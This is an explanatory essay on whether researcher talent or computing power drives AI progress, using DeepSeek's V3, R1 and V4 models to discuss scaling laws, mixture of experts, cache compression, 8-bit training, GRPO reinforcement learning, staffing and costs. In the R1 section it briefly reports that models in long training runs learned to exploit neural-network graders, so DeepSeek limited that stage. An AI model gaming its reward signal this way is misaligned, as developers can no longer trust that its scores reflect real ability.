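# Researchers or compute: how much individual talent drives AI progress, and what DeepSeek shows

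## The claim that a few researchers drive AI progress

DeepSeek-R1 is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025, and within about a week it had become the usual example for the claim that a few very good researchers, more than money or computing power, determine how fast AI improves. R1 did nearly as well on several tests as o1, the reasoning model that the American company OpenAI had announced four months earlier. The press reported that R1 cost under $6 million, but that figure covers only the training of the model on which DeepSeek built R1, not the research behind it.

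Investors reacted on Monday 27 January. Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use, fell 17% and lost roughly $600 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss for any company in US history. Nusca (2025) reported in *DeepSeek* that the chip designer Broadcom fell by over 19% and the US-listed shares of the chipmaker TSMC by more than 15%. Investors reasoned that if clever engineers could get the same results with far fewer chips, the world would need fewer of them.

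Many commentators concluded from DeepSeek that talent matters. In Stanford HAI's *How disruptive is DeepSeek?* (2025), a collection of faculty reactions, the political scientist Amy Zegart called talent "a major source of national power", and the computer scientist Yejin Choi wrote that the era of brute-force scale was ending. Three months later, Johnston and Zegart (2025) argued in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* that chip controls alone would not keep the United States ahead and that it had to compete for researchers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, instead attributed DeepSeek's success to more efficient training and to research that others had published openly, according to Capacity Media's *Meta's AI chief*.

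The share price is poor evidence for any of this. DeepSeek had published the training cost of the underlying model, V3, in December 2024, and a preview of R1 in November, so investors were reacting to old news. They were also guessing about demand for chips, which could rise or fall when models become cheaper. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei called the fall "baffling", because in his experience companies put their efficiency gains into training better models and end up spending more. Amodei is not a neutral source, since he runs Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek, and was arguing for tighter chip controls. But he seems to have been right about spending. Six months later, an IBM executive told McConnon and Nicoud, in *DeepSeek goes global, AI goes local*, that the large labs were acquiring talent and also "pouring more and more dollars into their models".

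### How compute, data and algorithms combine

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In a training run, computers feed the model a huge quantity of text, compare each prediction with the actual next token, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The average error is called the loss. R1 and o1 then went through a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

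Developers count the arithmetic used to build a model in floating-point operations (FLOP) and call the total compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. That figure covers only the final training run, which produces the released model. Labs use more compute on experiments beforehand.

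Scaling laws describe how a model's loss falls as compute, model size and training data grow. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss follows a power law. It is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, provided that model size and data grow too. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11%. That is a small reduction for a lot of money, but a modest drop in loss can mean a large change in what a model can do. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating the law as a theorem, since it is a curve fitted to experiments over a finite range.

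In that paper, Kaplan and colleagues varied the proportions of their networks, such as depth relative to width, by as much as a factor of 40 while holding the number of parameters fixed, and the loss changed by only a few percent. Many design choices that seem to require skill made almost no difference, which is some evidence against the view that progress is mostly craft.

Other choices mattered a great deal, including how to divide compute between model size and training text, which the same paper got wrong. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found that size and text should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the error to the earlier team's use of the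 same schedule for the size of training adjustments in every run, which made training on less text look less effective than it could be. To test their own rule, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training text. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and trained on more than four times the text, and it beat Gopher by over 7 points on MMLU, a broad exam-style test.

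Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with no more training compute because it used a better recipe. But Hoffmann and colleagues found that recipe by training 400 models, which few groups could have afforded, so even this clear example of progress from a better idea required a good deal of compute.

Researchers measure the value of such an improvement as a compute multiplier, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance. In Amodei's example, a multiplier of 2 lets a developer spend $5 million to reach a score that used to cost $10 million. He says every leading company regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes one of about 2, and occasionally one of about 10.

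Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a lab trains its next model on ten times as many chips for the same length of time, and its researchers have meanwhile found methods that need only a third of the compute for a given result. The lab then has thirty times the effective compute, so its new model should perform as well as one trained with the old methods on thirty times as many chips. On the curve of Kaplan and colleagues, the extra chips alone would lower the loss by about 11%, the new methods alone by about 5%, and the two together by about 16%.

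Because the two factors multiply, a good idea is worth more to a lab with more chips. A threefold gain is like adding 4,000 chips for a lab that has 2,000, and like adding 200,000 for a lab that has 100,000. If both labs learn the idea, the ratio between them stays the same. During the R1 debate, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that algorithmic breakthroughs and scaling are "complementary, not in competition", as quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *DeepSeek*.

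Effective compute is a simplification. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, relies on the concept but acknowledges that it reduces all algorithmic progress to one number. A single number hides the fact that some gains depend on scale. For these, the multiplier changes with the amount of compute, usually upwards, so a small lab that adopts such an idea gets less out of it than a large one does.

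### Four claims that people run together

"Talent beat money" can mean at least four things.

1. Algorithms matter as well as compute.
2. The people who find better algorithms are scarce.
3. A handful of those people account for most of the gains.
4. A small, skilled team can match a far richer rival.

The claim that algorithms matter is the easiest to check, because researchers can train models with old and new methods on equal compute and compare the results. Chinchilla and Gopher provide that comparison, and hardly anyone in the field disputes the claim. The size of the contribution is still an open question. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives a rough estimate that physical compute accounts for slightly under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute since 2014, and better methods for the rest. The estimate doesn't show who found those methods or how hard they were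 to find.

Scarcity is a claim about the labour market, so the relevant evidence is pay, hiring, what happens to a lab when researchers leave, and how often separate teams reach the same idea at about the same time. Pay is the most visible evidence, but it is hard to interpret. In August 2025, when some offers reportedly exceeded $100 million, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said companies were betting that a "medium-sized handful of people" would work out the remaining ideas. *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet* (Ma, 2025) reports that in the same interview he guessed that tens or even hundreds of thousands of people in the world could do this kind of work. Altman also tied the pay to how much companies were spending on compute, which suggests another explanation for the high offers. A firm about to spend billions on chips will pay a great deal for someone who can use them even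 slightly better, whether or not such people are rare. The skill it is paying for, choosing which ideas and experiments deserve the compute, is often called research taste.

To show that a handful of people account for most of the gains, one would have to trace the gains to particular inventions, trace those inventions to people, and estimate how long everyone else would have needed to make them. Some evidence supports the first step. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the efficiency gain it measures, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to a single change in network design, the move to the Transformer, and most of the remainder to the Chinchilla correction. But a few inventions can still have many inventors, and the Chinchilla paper alone has 22 authors. Anecdotes about brilliant researchers also nearly always omit the last step. If a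 rival group would have found the same thing six months later, the discoverers brought it forward by only six months, however much it improved efficiency.

R1 is the most direct evidence on whether a small team can match a rich one, but it is a single case, and it concerns a follower. OpenAI had already shown that reinforcement learning on reasoning problems worked, and Choi argues in the Stanford collection that after such a "proof of existence" it is only a matter of time before others get there. Christopher Manning, her computer science colleague, called R1 "a breakthrough in nimbly catching up". A fair test would follow labs with unequal budgets for years and separate catching up from pulling ahead. It would also have to allow for distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks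 AI's inputs and results, favors compute, concluding that a lab with a tenth of its rivals' compute can narrow the gap but probably cannot close it.

These claims do not stand or fall together. If the best researchers all work at the richest labs, a handful of people could be driving progress while no small team ever keeps up. The reverse is possible too, and R1 may be an instance of it. OpenAI had worked for years on the methods behind o1, whereas Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* guesses that DeepSeek needed four months at most once o1 was public. If that is right, either DeepSeek's staff are exceptional or the idea was easy to reproduce once people knew that it worked. The second reading counts against the scarcity of talent. (Second Thoughts also passes on an observation that muddies the comparison: DeepSeek's papers from 2024 show the company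 already working in this direction.)

### "The Bitter Lesson"

The best-known statement of the opposing view, Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), predates the dispute about DeepSeek. Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit more computation work best in the end, "and by a large margin". In his account, computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers plan as if the amount available to them were fixed, so they build their own knowledge of the problem into the system. This helps at first but then stops helping, and others overtake them with cruder methods and bigger computers.

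His cases come from four fields. Specialists in computer chess tried to encode human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same course 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a government-sponsored speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Computer vision researchers replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes with neural networks that learn from data.

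Sutton's essay defeats less of the talent view than its admirers tend to assume. Search and learning are algorithms, and people had to invent them. Sutton argues against writing human expertise into the machine, but DeepSeek's savings came mostly from a different kind of cleverness, making the same general method run on less hardware. He also picked his cases with hindsight and did not count the general, compute-intensive methods that failed. And he describes progress over decades, while AI companies compete over months. The essay is stronger against the hope that a lab with less compute can keep up through ingenuity. If the ideas that last are the ones that improve with more compute, they are worth most to the labs that have the most of it.

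In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had gone through an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and was now returning to research, "just with big computers". He said that the supply of training text is finite and that he did not believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. His company has raised far less money than its rivals, so he has reason to hope he is right. He conceded that compute becomes one of the big things that set labs apart when they all work within the same paradigm.

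### Why forecasters care

Forecasts of AI progress depend on what limits it. If the limit is compute, forecasters need to track chip factories, electricity, budgets and export controls. If it is talent, they need to track the supply of able researchers and when AI systems can take over their work. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists three disputes that depend on how software improves: how DeepSeek caught up so fast, when AI will reach human-level generality, and whether automating AI research would make progress accelerate.

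The last of these matters most. Some forecasters expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems find better algorithms, the improved systems find still better ones, and progress speeds up without any new chips. This requires research labour to keep producing gains while compute does not grow. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review of past inventions which found that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. That finding makes such an explosion less likely. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* says that scale-dependence could support an argument for or against an explosion, depending on what else one assumes.

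Suppose the supply of chips stopped growing for two years. If researchers could still triple efficiency each year using their existing machines, effective compute would rise ninefold. But if large gains appear only in ever larger experiments, those gains would end soon after the chip supply stopped growing, and hiring more brilliant people would do little to bring them back.

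## What DeepSeek changed in how models are built and trained

DeepSeek made R1 by training an existing model, V3, with reinforcement learning, and most of the savings people associate with R1 come from V3. V3's two main design ideas came from V2, which DeepSeek released in May 2024. The company published long technical reports on these models, so outsiders can tell fairly precisely what was new and what DeepSeek borrowed. It is harder to establish how much each idea saved, because nearly all the measurements are DeepSeek's own and some savings lack a controlled comparison.

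Only some of these ideas improve algorithmic efficiency, meaning that they reduce the arithmetic needed to reach a given level of performance. Others do the same arithmetic in fewer chip-hours, or reduce the memory that the finished model needs when people use it. Measuring progress in FLOP therefore misses the savings in time and memory.

### Mixture of experts

V3 is a Transformer, a stack of layers (61 in V3) that each have two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. In an ordinary or "dense" model, every token passes through all the parameters, so doubling the number of parameters doubles the arithmetic per token.

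A mixture of experts replaces the single feed-forward network with many smaller ones, the experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. V3 has 256 experts in every layer but the first three, plus one shared expert that processes every token. The router computes a score between 0 and 1 for each expert, based on how well the token's internal representation matches that expert's vector. It keeps the eight highest-scoring experts, rescales their scores to add up to 1, and uses these as weights when it adds up the eight outputs. V3 therefore uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, according to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

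At six operations per token for each parameter used, training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed 18 times as much, but it would presumably also have been better than V3, so that ratio overstates the saving. A fairer estimate depends on how large a dense model has to be to match V3, and DeepSeek gives only a partial answer. It compared the base version of V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that uses 11 times as many parameters per token. V3 scored 61.6% against 49.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 87.1% against 84.4% on MMLU, while Llama did slightly better on a few tests of general knowledge and common sense. The two companies used different training text, and DeepSeek had raised the share of mathematics and code in its own, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts.

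The mixture of experts predates DeepSeek, whose report cites versions from 2017 and 2021. DeepSeek split the experts into much smaller ones than before and added the shared expert, and V2 already used both changes.

V3 introduced a new way to spread work evenly among the experts. Routers tend to send too much text to a few experts, so the others get little training. This also wastes hardware, because the experts are on different chips and those holding rarely used experts sit idle. Developers usually address this by adding a penalty for uneven loads, called an auxiliary loss, to the quantity that training minimizes. The model is then no longer trained purely to predict text, and a strong penalty makes its predictions worse.

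V3 instead gives each expert an adjustable number, called a bias, which the router adds to the expert's score when it picks the top eight. After each training step, the bias goes down by 0.001 if the expert received too many tokens and up by 0.001 if it received too few. Suppose only one of the eight places is left for a token, and an overloaded expert scores 0.600 while an underloaded one scores 0.598. Two steps later, the adjusted scores are 0.598 and 0.600, so the token goes to the underloaded expert. The unadjusted scores still determine the weights in the final sum, so the bias affects where tokens go but not how much each expert's output counts.

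To test this, DeepSeek trained pairs of models that differed only in the balancing method. With 229 billion parameters, the bias method raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 70.7% to 74.5%, and the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 40.2% to 46.3%. MMLU fell by about a point. A further experiment is less flattering to the invention. In models with 1 billion parameters, the usual penalty, which pushes for even loads within each piece of text, gave a loss of 2.258. The bias method gave 2.253. But so did a penalty that pushed for even loads only across a whole batch of texts. It seems that the improvement came from relaxing the requirement, and that the old method could have delivered it too. (V3 itself kept a very small penalty within each text as a safeguard.)

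### Attention with a smaller memory

Attention compares the current token with all the earlier ones. V3 does this in 128 parallel "heads". In each head, every earlier token has a key vector, which the model compares with the current token, and a value vector, which holds the information passed to the current token if they match. Keys and values don't change once computed, so the system stores them in the KV cache, which grows with every token. In long conversations the cache fills much of the chip's memory, which limits how many users one chip can serve.

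V3's published dimensions are enough to work out the saving. Each head uses vectors of 128 numbers, so ordinary attention would store

128 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) = 32,768 numbers

per token in each layer. V3's method, multi-head latent attention, stores one compressed vector of 512 numbers, from which learned matrices rebuild the keys and values for all 128 heads when the model needs them. It also stores a vector of 64 numbers that carries the token's position and that all the heads share. That makes

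512 + 64 = 576 numbers,

or 57 times fewer. Over 61 layers, with two bytes per number, the cache shrinks from about 4 megabytes per token to 70 kilobytes. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the longest that V3 accepts, it shrinks from roughly 512 gigabytes to 9.

However, few rivals still used ordinary attention at the time. Many models already let groups of heads share their keys and values. A later report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes one common arrangement with eight shared sets. This arrangement requires 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers per token and layer, 3.6 times as many as V3 needs. V3's saving is still substantial, but much smaller than the factor of 57 over ordinary attention.

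So shrinking the cache was an old aim, but DeepSeek had its own method, which was to compress keys and values together into one vector. The company introduced this method in V2 and says that it performed about as well as ordinary attention. It did not much reduce the cost of V3's final training run. It mattered more for R1, because a reasoning model generates thousands of tokens before it answers, and its reinforcement learning consists largely of generating millions of such answers.

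### Training V3 on restricted chips

DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 chip made for China. Nvidia had slowed the links between chips to comply with American export rules. Two of DeepSeek's techniques used this hardware more efficiently without changing the number of operations.

One change was to do most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. Eight bits leave room for a sign, four bits of exponent and only three bits for the digits, so the range is narrow. Developers normally fit numbers into that range by rescaling a whole table at once, so one unusually large entry pushes the small ones towards zero. DeepSeek rescaled small groups separately, so an outlier affects only its own group. Each group was 128 numbers for the values passing through the network and a block of 128 by 128 for the network's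 parameters.

A second problem was that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of the running total when it adds up many 8-bit products. In a test with sums of 4,096 terms, DeepSeek found errors of nearly 2%. DeepSeek's engineers therefore moved the partial total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 terms. They also kept the most sensitive parts of the network, including attention and the router, in higher precision.

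DeepSeek tested the method by training two smaller models, the larger about the size of V2, on roughly a trillion tokens with both 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. The 8-bit loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit loss. On the scaling curve of Kaplan and colleagues, a loss 0.25% higher corresponds to about 5% less compute, so even the worst case seems worth accepting for multiplications that run up to twice as fast. Others had trained with 8-bit numbers before, but DeepSeek claims to have been the first to show that it works for an extremely large model. DeepSeek also points out that Nvidia had already announced support for a very similar form of fine-grained rescaling in its next generation of chips.

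The other technique dealt with the slow links between machines, which carried 50 gigabytes per second, against 160 within a machine. V3's experts were spread over 64 chips in eight machines, so in every layer each token's data had to travel to the chips with the right experts and back. DeepSeek found that communication took about as long as calculation, so chips that did one after the other would be idle about half the time.

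Its solution, DualPipe, is a schedule that always has two batches in progress. Training on a batch takes a forward pass, which produces the predictions, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. DualPipe pairs the forward pass of one batch with the backward pass of another and cuts both into small pieces, so that a chip can calculate for one batch while data for the other is in transit. The engineers also limited each token to four machines and reserved 20 of the chip's 132 processing units for moving data. DualPipe requires keeping two copies of the parameters in memory. It combines two ideas from earlier schedules, feeding batches in from both ends and splitting up the backward pass, and adds the pairing.

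If the overlap was nearly complete, as DeepSeek says, it cut training time by at most about half compared with a schedule that had no overlap, and by less compared with the schedules other large labs were using. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that a later version, which overlaps the two at a finer grain, made the company's models run 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a strong implementation without it, on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

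V3 also had a slightly different training task. Most language models learn to predict only the next token, but V3 also learned to predict the one after that, using an extra module at the end of the network. The idea came from a 2024 paper by Gloeckle and colleagues, who predicted the additional tokens independently. DeepSeek predicted them in sequence, so that the second prediction takes the first token into account. When DeepSeek compared 229-billion-parameter models trained with and without the extra prediction, the HumanEval score rose from 44.5% to 53.7%, but HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gain was about 15 problems. GSM8K and MATH rose by less than two points, MMLU fell by almost one, and the model's fit to ordinary text hardly changed. The benefit is clearer when the model generates text. The second prediction is right 85 to 90% of the time, and each correct one lets the model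 skip a step, so V3 produces text 1.8 times as fast.

### Group relative policy optimization

The step from V3 to R1 depended on an algorithm that DeepSeek had published almost a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a small mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. In reinforcement learning, a grader gives each answer a reward, but how strongly training should reinforce the answer also depends on how hard the question is for the model. A correct answer is worth reinforcing more when the model nearly always gets the question wrong than when the question is easy, because success on an easy question carries little information. The algorithm therefore subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, from the actual reward. The difference is called the advantage.

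The standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network, the value model, which is trained to predict the reward from the text so far. The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained and takes up a comparable amount of memory. It is also hard to train, because the grader typically scores only the finished answer, and the value model has to estimate from that single score how promising each earlier token was.

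Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the value model. It samples a group of answers to the same question and compares them with each other. If the rewards are r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

If a model gives four answers to a mathematics problem and only the first is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the first answer and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other three. If two of the four had been right, the advantages would be +1 and −1, so a correct answer gets a larger advantage when correct answers are rarer. If all four are right or all four are wrong,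 every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

The rest of the algorithm comes from PPO. It multiplies each advantage by the ratio between the answer's new and old probability, limits how far this ratio can push any single update, and subtracts a penalty if the model drifts too far from a reference copy of itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes GRPO as a close relative of PPO whose main benefit is that it uses less memory, because the system holds two copies of the model instead of three. The textbook also notes that GRPO usually needs many more answers per question, because the comparison within the group is its only source of information. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question for its mathematics model.

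Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised that model's score on GSM8K from 82.9% to 88.2% and on MATH from 46.8% to 51.7%. These figures compare the model before and after reinforcement learning, so they show that the method works, but not that it works better than PPO would have.

### R1-Zero and R1

Developers had usually started with worked solutions written by people when training a model to reason step by step. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experiment that skipped this stage. The researchers applied GRPO directly to the base version of V3, which had only learned to predict text, to produce R1-Zero.

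The rewards came from simple checks. A program compared the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or ran the model's code against test cases. DeepSeek also gave a reward for placing the reasoning between the required markers. It avoided using neural networks as graders because it had found that models in long training runs learn to exploit such graders' mistakes. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each. Over 10,400 steps, the model produced about 5.3 million answers, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long.

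During training, DeepSeek tracked the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. The score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the model answered each problem repeatedly and its most common answer counted. Its answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, without any reward for length, and came to include checks of earlier steps and new attempts using different methods. At one point the model suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often, which the researchers called an "aha moment".

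OpenAI had not published how it trained o1. R1-Zero showed that a good base model, questions with checkable answers, and an algorithm similar to a standard one from 2017 are enough to train a reasoning model. This was DeepSeek's most important finding, and it fits the view that the idea behind o1 was easy to reproduce. DeepSeek says the base model, V3, could already produce plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning picked out and strengthened the good ones. It also says that V3's training text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages in it held a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, though the company had not included them on purpose. According to DeepSeek, the reinforcement learning requires hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers, and enough compute.

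R1-Zero was not much use as a product because it switched between English and Chinese while reasoning, wrote text that was hard to read, and did badly at anything other than problem solving. DeepSeek fixed these faults in four stages.

1. It trained the base model on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an added reward for the share of words in the right language.
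3. It had the model generate many answers, kept the good ones, added other material such as writing tasks, and trained on the mixture. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), puts the total at about 800,000 examples.
4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers, as judged by neural networks. This part lasted only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because with more of it the model began to exploit the judges.

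DeepSeek tested the model after every stage, which makes it possible to see what each repair cost.

| Test | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics contest) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
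| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |

Training on the readable examples in stage 1 made the model far better at following instructions and much worse at mathematics. The second stage recovered most of the loss on AIME, but the finished R1 still scored below R1-Zero on the Chinese contest and GPQA. Making the model pleasant to use seems to have reduced its ability somewhat. DeepSeek separately reports that rewarding the model for sticking to one language slightly lowered performance.

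R1's 71.5% on GPQA Diamond was close to the best available in January 2025, but by September 2026 a much cheaper DeepSeek model had scored 90.9%.

### From V3.2 to V4.1-Flash

After R1, DeepSeek worked mainly on processing long texts more efficiently. Models had begun to work as agents, which run programs, read the output and decide what to do next. A single task could fill hundreds of thousands of tokens. Compressing the cache means each earlier token takes less memory to store, but the model still has to compare the current token with all of them. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the total number of comparisons.

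DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025. It has the same number of parameters as V3 but makes fewer of these comparisons. A small component called the indexer, which uses little compute, gives every earlier token a rough score, and full attention then uses only the highest-scoring tokens. The company calls this DeepSeek Sparse Attention.

The V4 models of 2026 added compression along the length of the text. Some layers merge every four tokens into one entry and then use the indexer to select the 512 or 1,024 most relevant entries. Others merge every 128 tokens into one entry and use all the entries, so a text of a million tokens becomes fewer than 8,000 entries. Both kinds of layer keep the most recent 128 tokens uncompressed. DeepSeek reports that to generate one token at the end of a million-token text, V4-Pro, the larger model, needs 27% of the arithmetic and 10% of the cache that V3.2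 needs, even though V4-Pro uses more parameters per token. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10% of the arithmetic and 7% of the cache.

Much of the rest of V4 came from outside DeepSeek. Other researchers developed its training algorithm, Muon, and published it in 2024. Hyper-connections, which run several parallel streams of information between layers instead of one, were also developed by others. When DeepSeek used hyper-connections in networks with many layers, they became numerically unstable. The company added a constraint on how the streams mix, which keeps the signal from growing as it passes from layer to layer.

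V4's loss also spiked repeatedly during training, which V3's had not, and going back to an earlier checkpoint did not stop the spikes from recurring. The engineers found two remedies, one of which was to choose each token's experts with a slightly older copy of the parameters, but they say in *DeepSeek-V4* that they don't fully understand why either works. This work takes skill, but people acquire that skill by training very large models, which a lab without the chips can't do. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro's reasoning trailed the best models by three to six months.

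In September 2026 DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, and its report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes further work in the same direction. One change nearly halves the arithmetic needed to process a prompt. The upper 20 of the model's 40 layers now compute most of their keys and values from the output of layer 20, so a prompt has to pass through only the lower 20. The idea builds on YOCO, a 2024 design by another group.

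Layers also share their caches. Of the 38 layers that attend to the whole text, only four store their own entries. Three of those store one entry for every two tokens and the fourth stores one for every token, for a total of 2.5 entries per token. Each entry takes up 288 bytes, because DeepSeek now stores entries as 4-bit numbers, and the key that the indexer uses adds 68. Multiplying 356 bytes by 2.5 gives the 890 bytes per token that DeepSeek reports for V4.1-Flash. V4-Flash needed about four times as much. V3 needed about 70,000 bytes by the calculation above, and DeepSeek's first model, from before V2, needed 437 times as much as V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek warns that in situations it has not tested, the model might occasionally select the wrong entries.

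The final training runs don't show a similar fall. The estimates in the last column below again assume six operations per parameter per token and exclude attention, reinforcement learning and all experiments.

| Model | Parameters | Used per token | Training text (tokens) | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
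| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| V4.1-Flash | 552 billion, plus 196 billion in lookup tables | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |

The base version of V4-Flash took about three-quarters of V3's training compute and beat the base version of V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's tests, though not on several tests of code and mathematics. This is a real gain in efficiency, but DeepSeek also trained V4-Pro with about three times V3's compute, which is what Amodei said companies do with their savings. The base version of V4.1-Flash roughly equals V4-Pro's in reasoning and code with less than half the compute, but falls well short of it in factual recall (42.3% against 55.2% on a test of short factual questions). It also took about 1.7 times the compute of V4-Flash, the model it replaced, so better methods can't account for all of its improvement over that model.

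The largest improvements were in agent tasks. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, V4.1-Flash solved 74.2% of the problems, compared with 54.4% for V4-Flash and 74.0% for Anthropic's Opus 5. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which requires expert knowledge of scientific fields, V4.1-Flash scored 31.2%, up from 7.0% for V4-Flash but below Opus 5's 51.8%.

DeepSeek attributes essentially all of the gains from this last phase of training to more, better and more varied practice tasks. It says that the gains did not come from a new algorithm, and that it used "a fixed and unremarkable optimization procedure". AI agents built many of the tasks out of public code, other agents attempted them, and others looked for errors and repaired them. The company concluded that work on data and practice environments is currently much more worthwhile than work on new algorithms. Designing such a system takes able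 engineers, and running DeepSeek's also took millions of simulated computers operating at the same time.

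## DeepSeek's staff, chips and training costs

DeepSeek's staff was fairly small and, according to its founder, mostly young, but the company was not poor. The popular account of R1, in which a small group of brilliant young researchers with little money and few chips caught up with much richer companies, is only partly right. The $5.6 million in the headlines is the rental price of the chips for one training run. Outside estimates of what DeepSeek had spent on computing by then run from about half a billion dollars to more than $1.6 billion, and in 2026 the company raised more than $20 billion.

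### The people behind the papers

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had founded earlier. In a July 2024 interview, which the Chinese outlet Waves published as *揭秘DeepSeek*, he said that the people who built V2 were recent graduates of leading Chinese universities, doctoral students on internships and people a few years out of university, and that none had come back from abroad. He looked for ability and curiosity more than experience. Staff could use the company's chips to try out ideas without asking for approval. This is an attractive way to run a lab, but it requires spare chips.

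For a study published by Stanford's Hoover Institution, Johnston and Zegart collected the names of 223 people credited in five DeepSeek papers, from the company's first language model in January 2024 to R1 a year later. They looked these people up in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, which had profiles for 211 of them and listed institutions for 201. Of the people with listed institutions, 111 (55%) had only ever belonged to Chinese ones. Just 49 (24%) had ever belonged to an American one, and 31 of the 49 had spent only a year in the United States.

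That supports what Liang said about homegrown staff. But Johnston and Zegart reject the idea that the team was inexperienced, because its members' citation records compare well with those of the people who worked on OpenAI's o1. (The h-index in the table is a rough measure of a research record. Someone with an h-index of 10 has ten papers with at least ten citations each.)

| Group | Mean citations | Median citations | Median h-index |
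|---|---|---|---|
| All DeepSeek authors | 1,059 | 249 | 7 |
| The 31 authors credited on all five papers | 1,554 | 501 | 10 |
| DeepSeek authors with US experience | 2,200 | 565 | 12 |
| Authors of OpenAI's o1 safety report | 4,403 | 338 | 6 |

OpenAI has the higher mean in these figures because a few of its authors are very highly cited, but the typical DeepSeek author has a slightly higher h-index.

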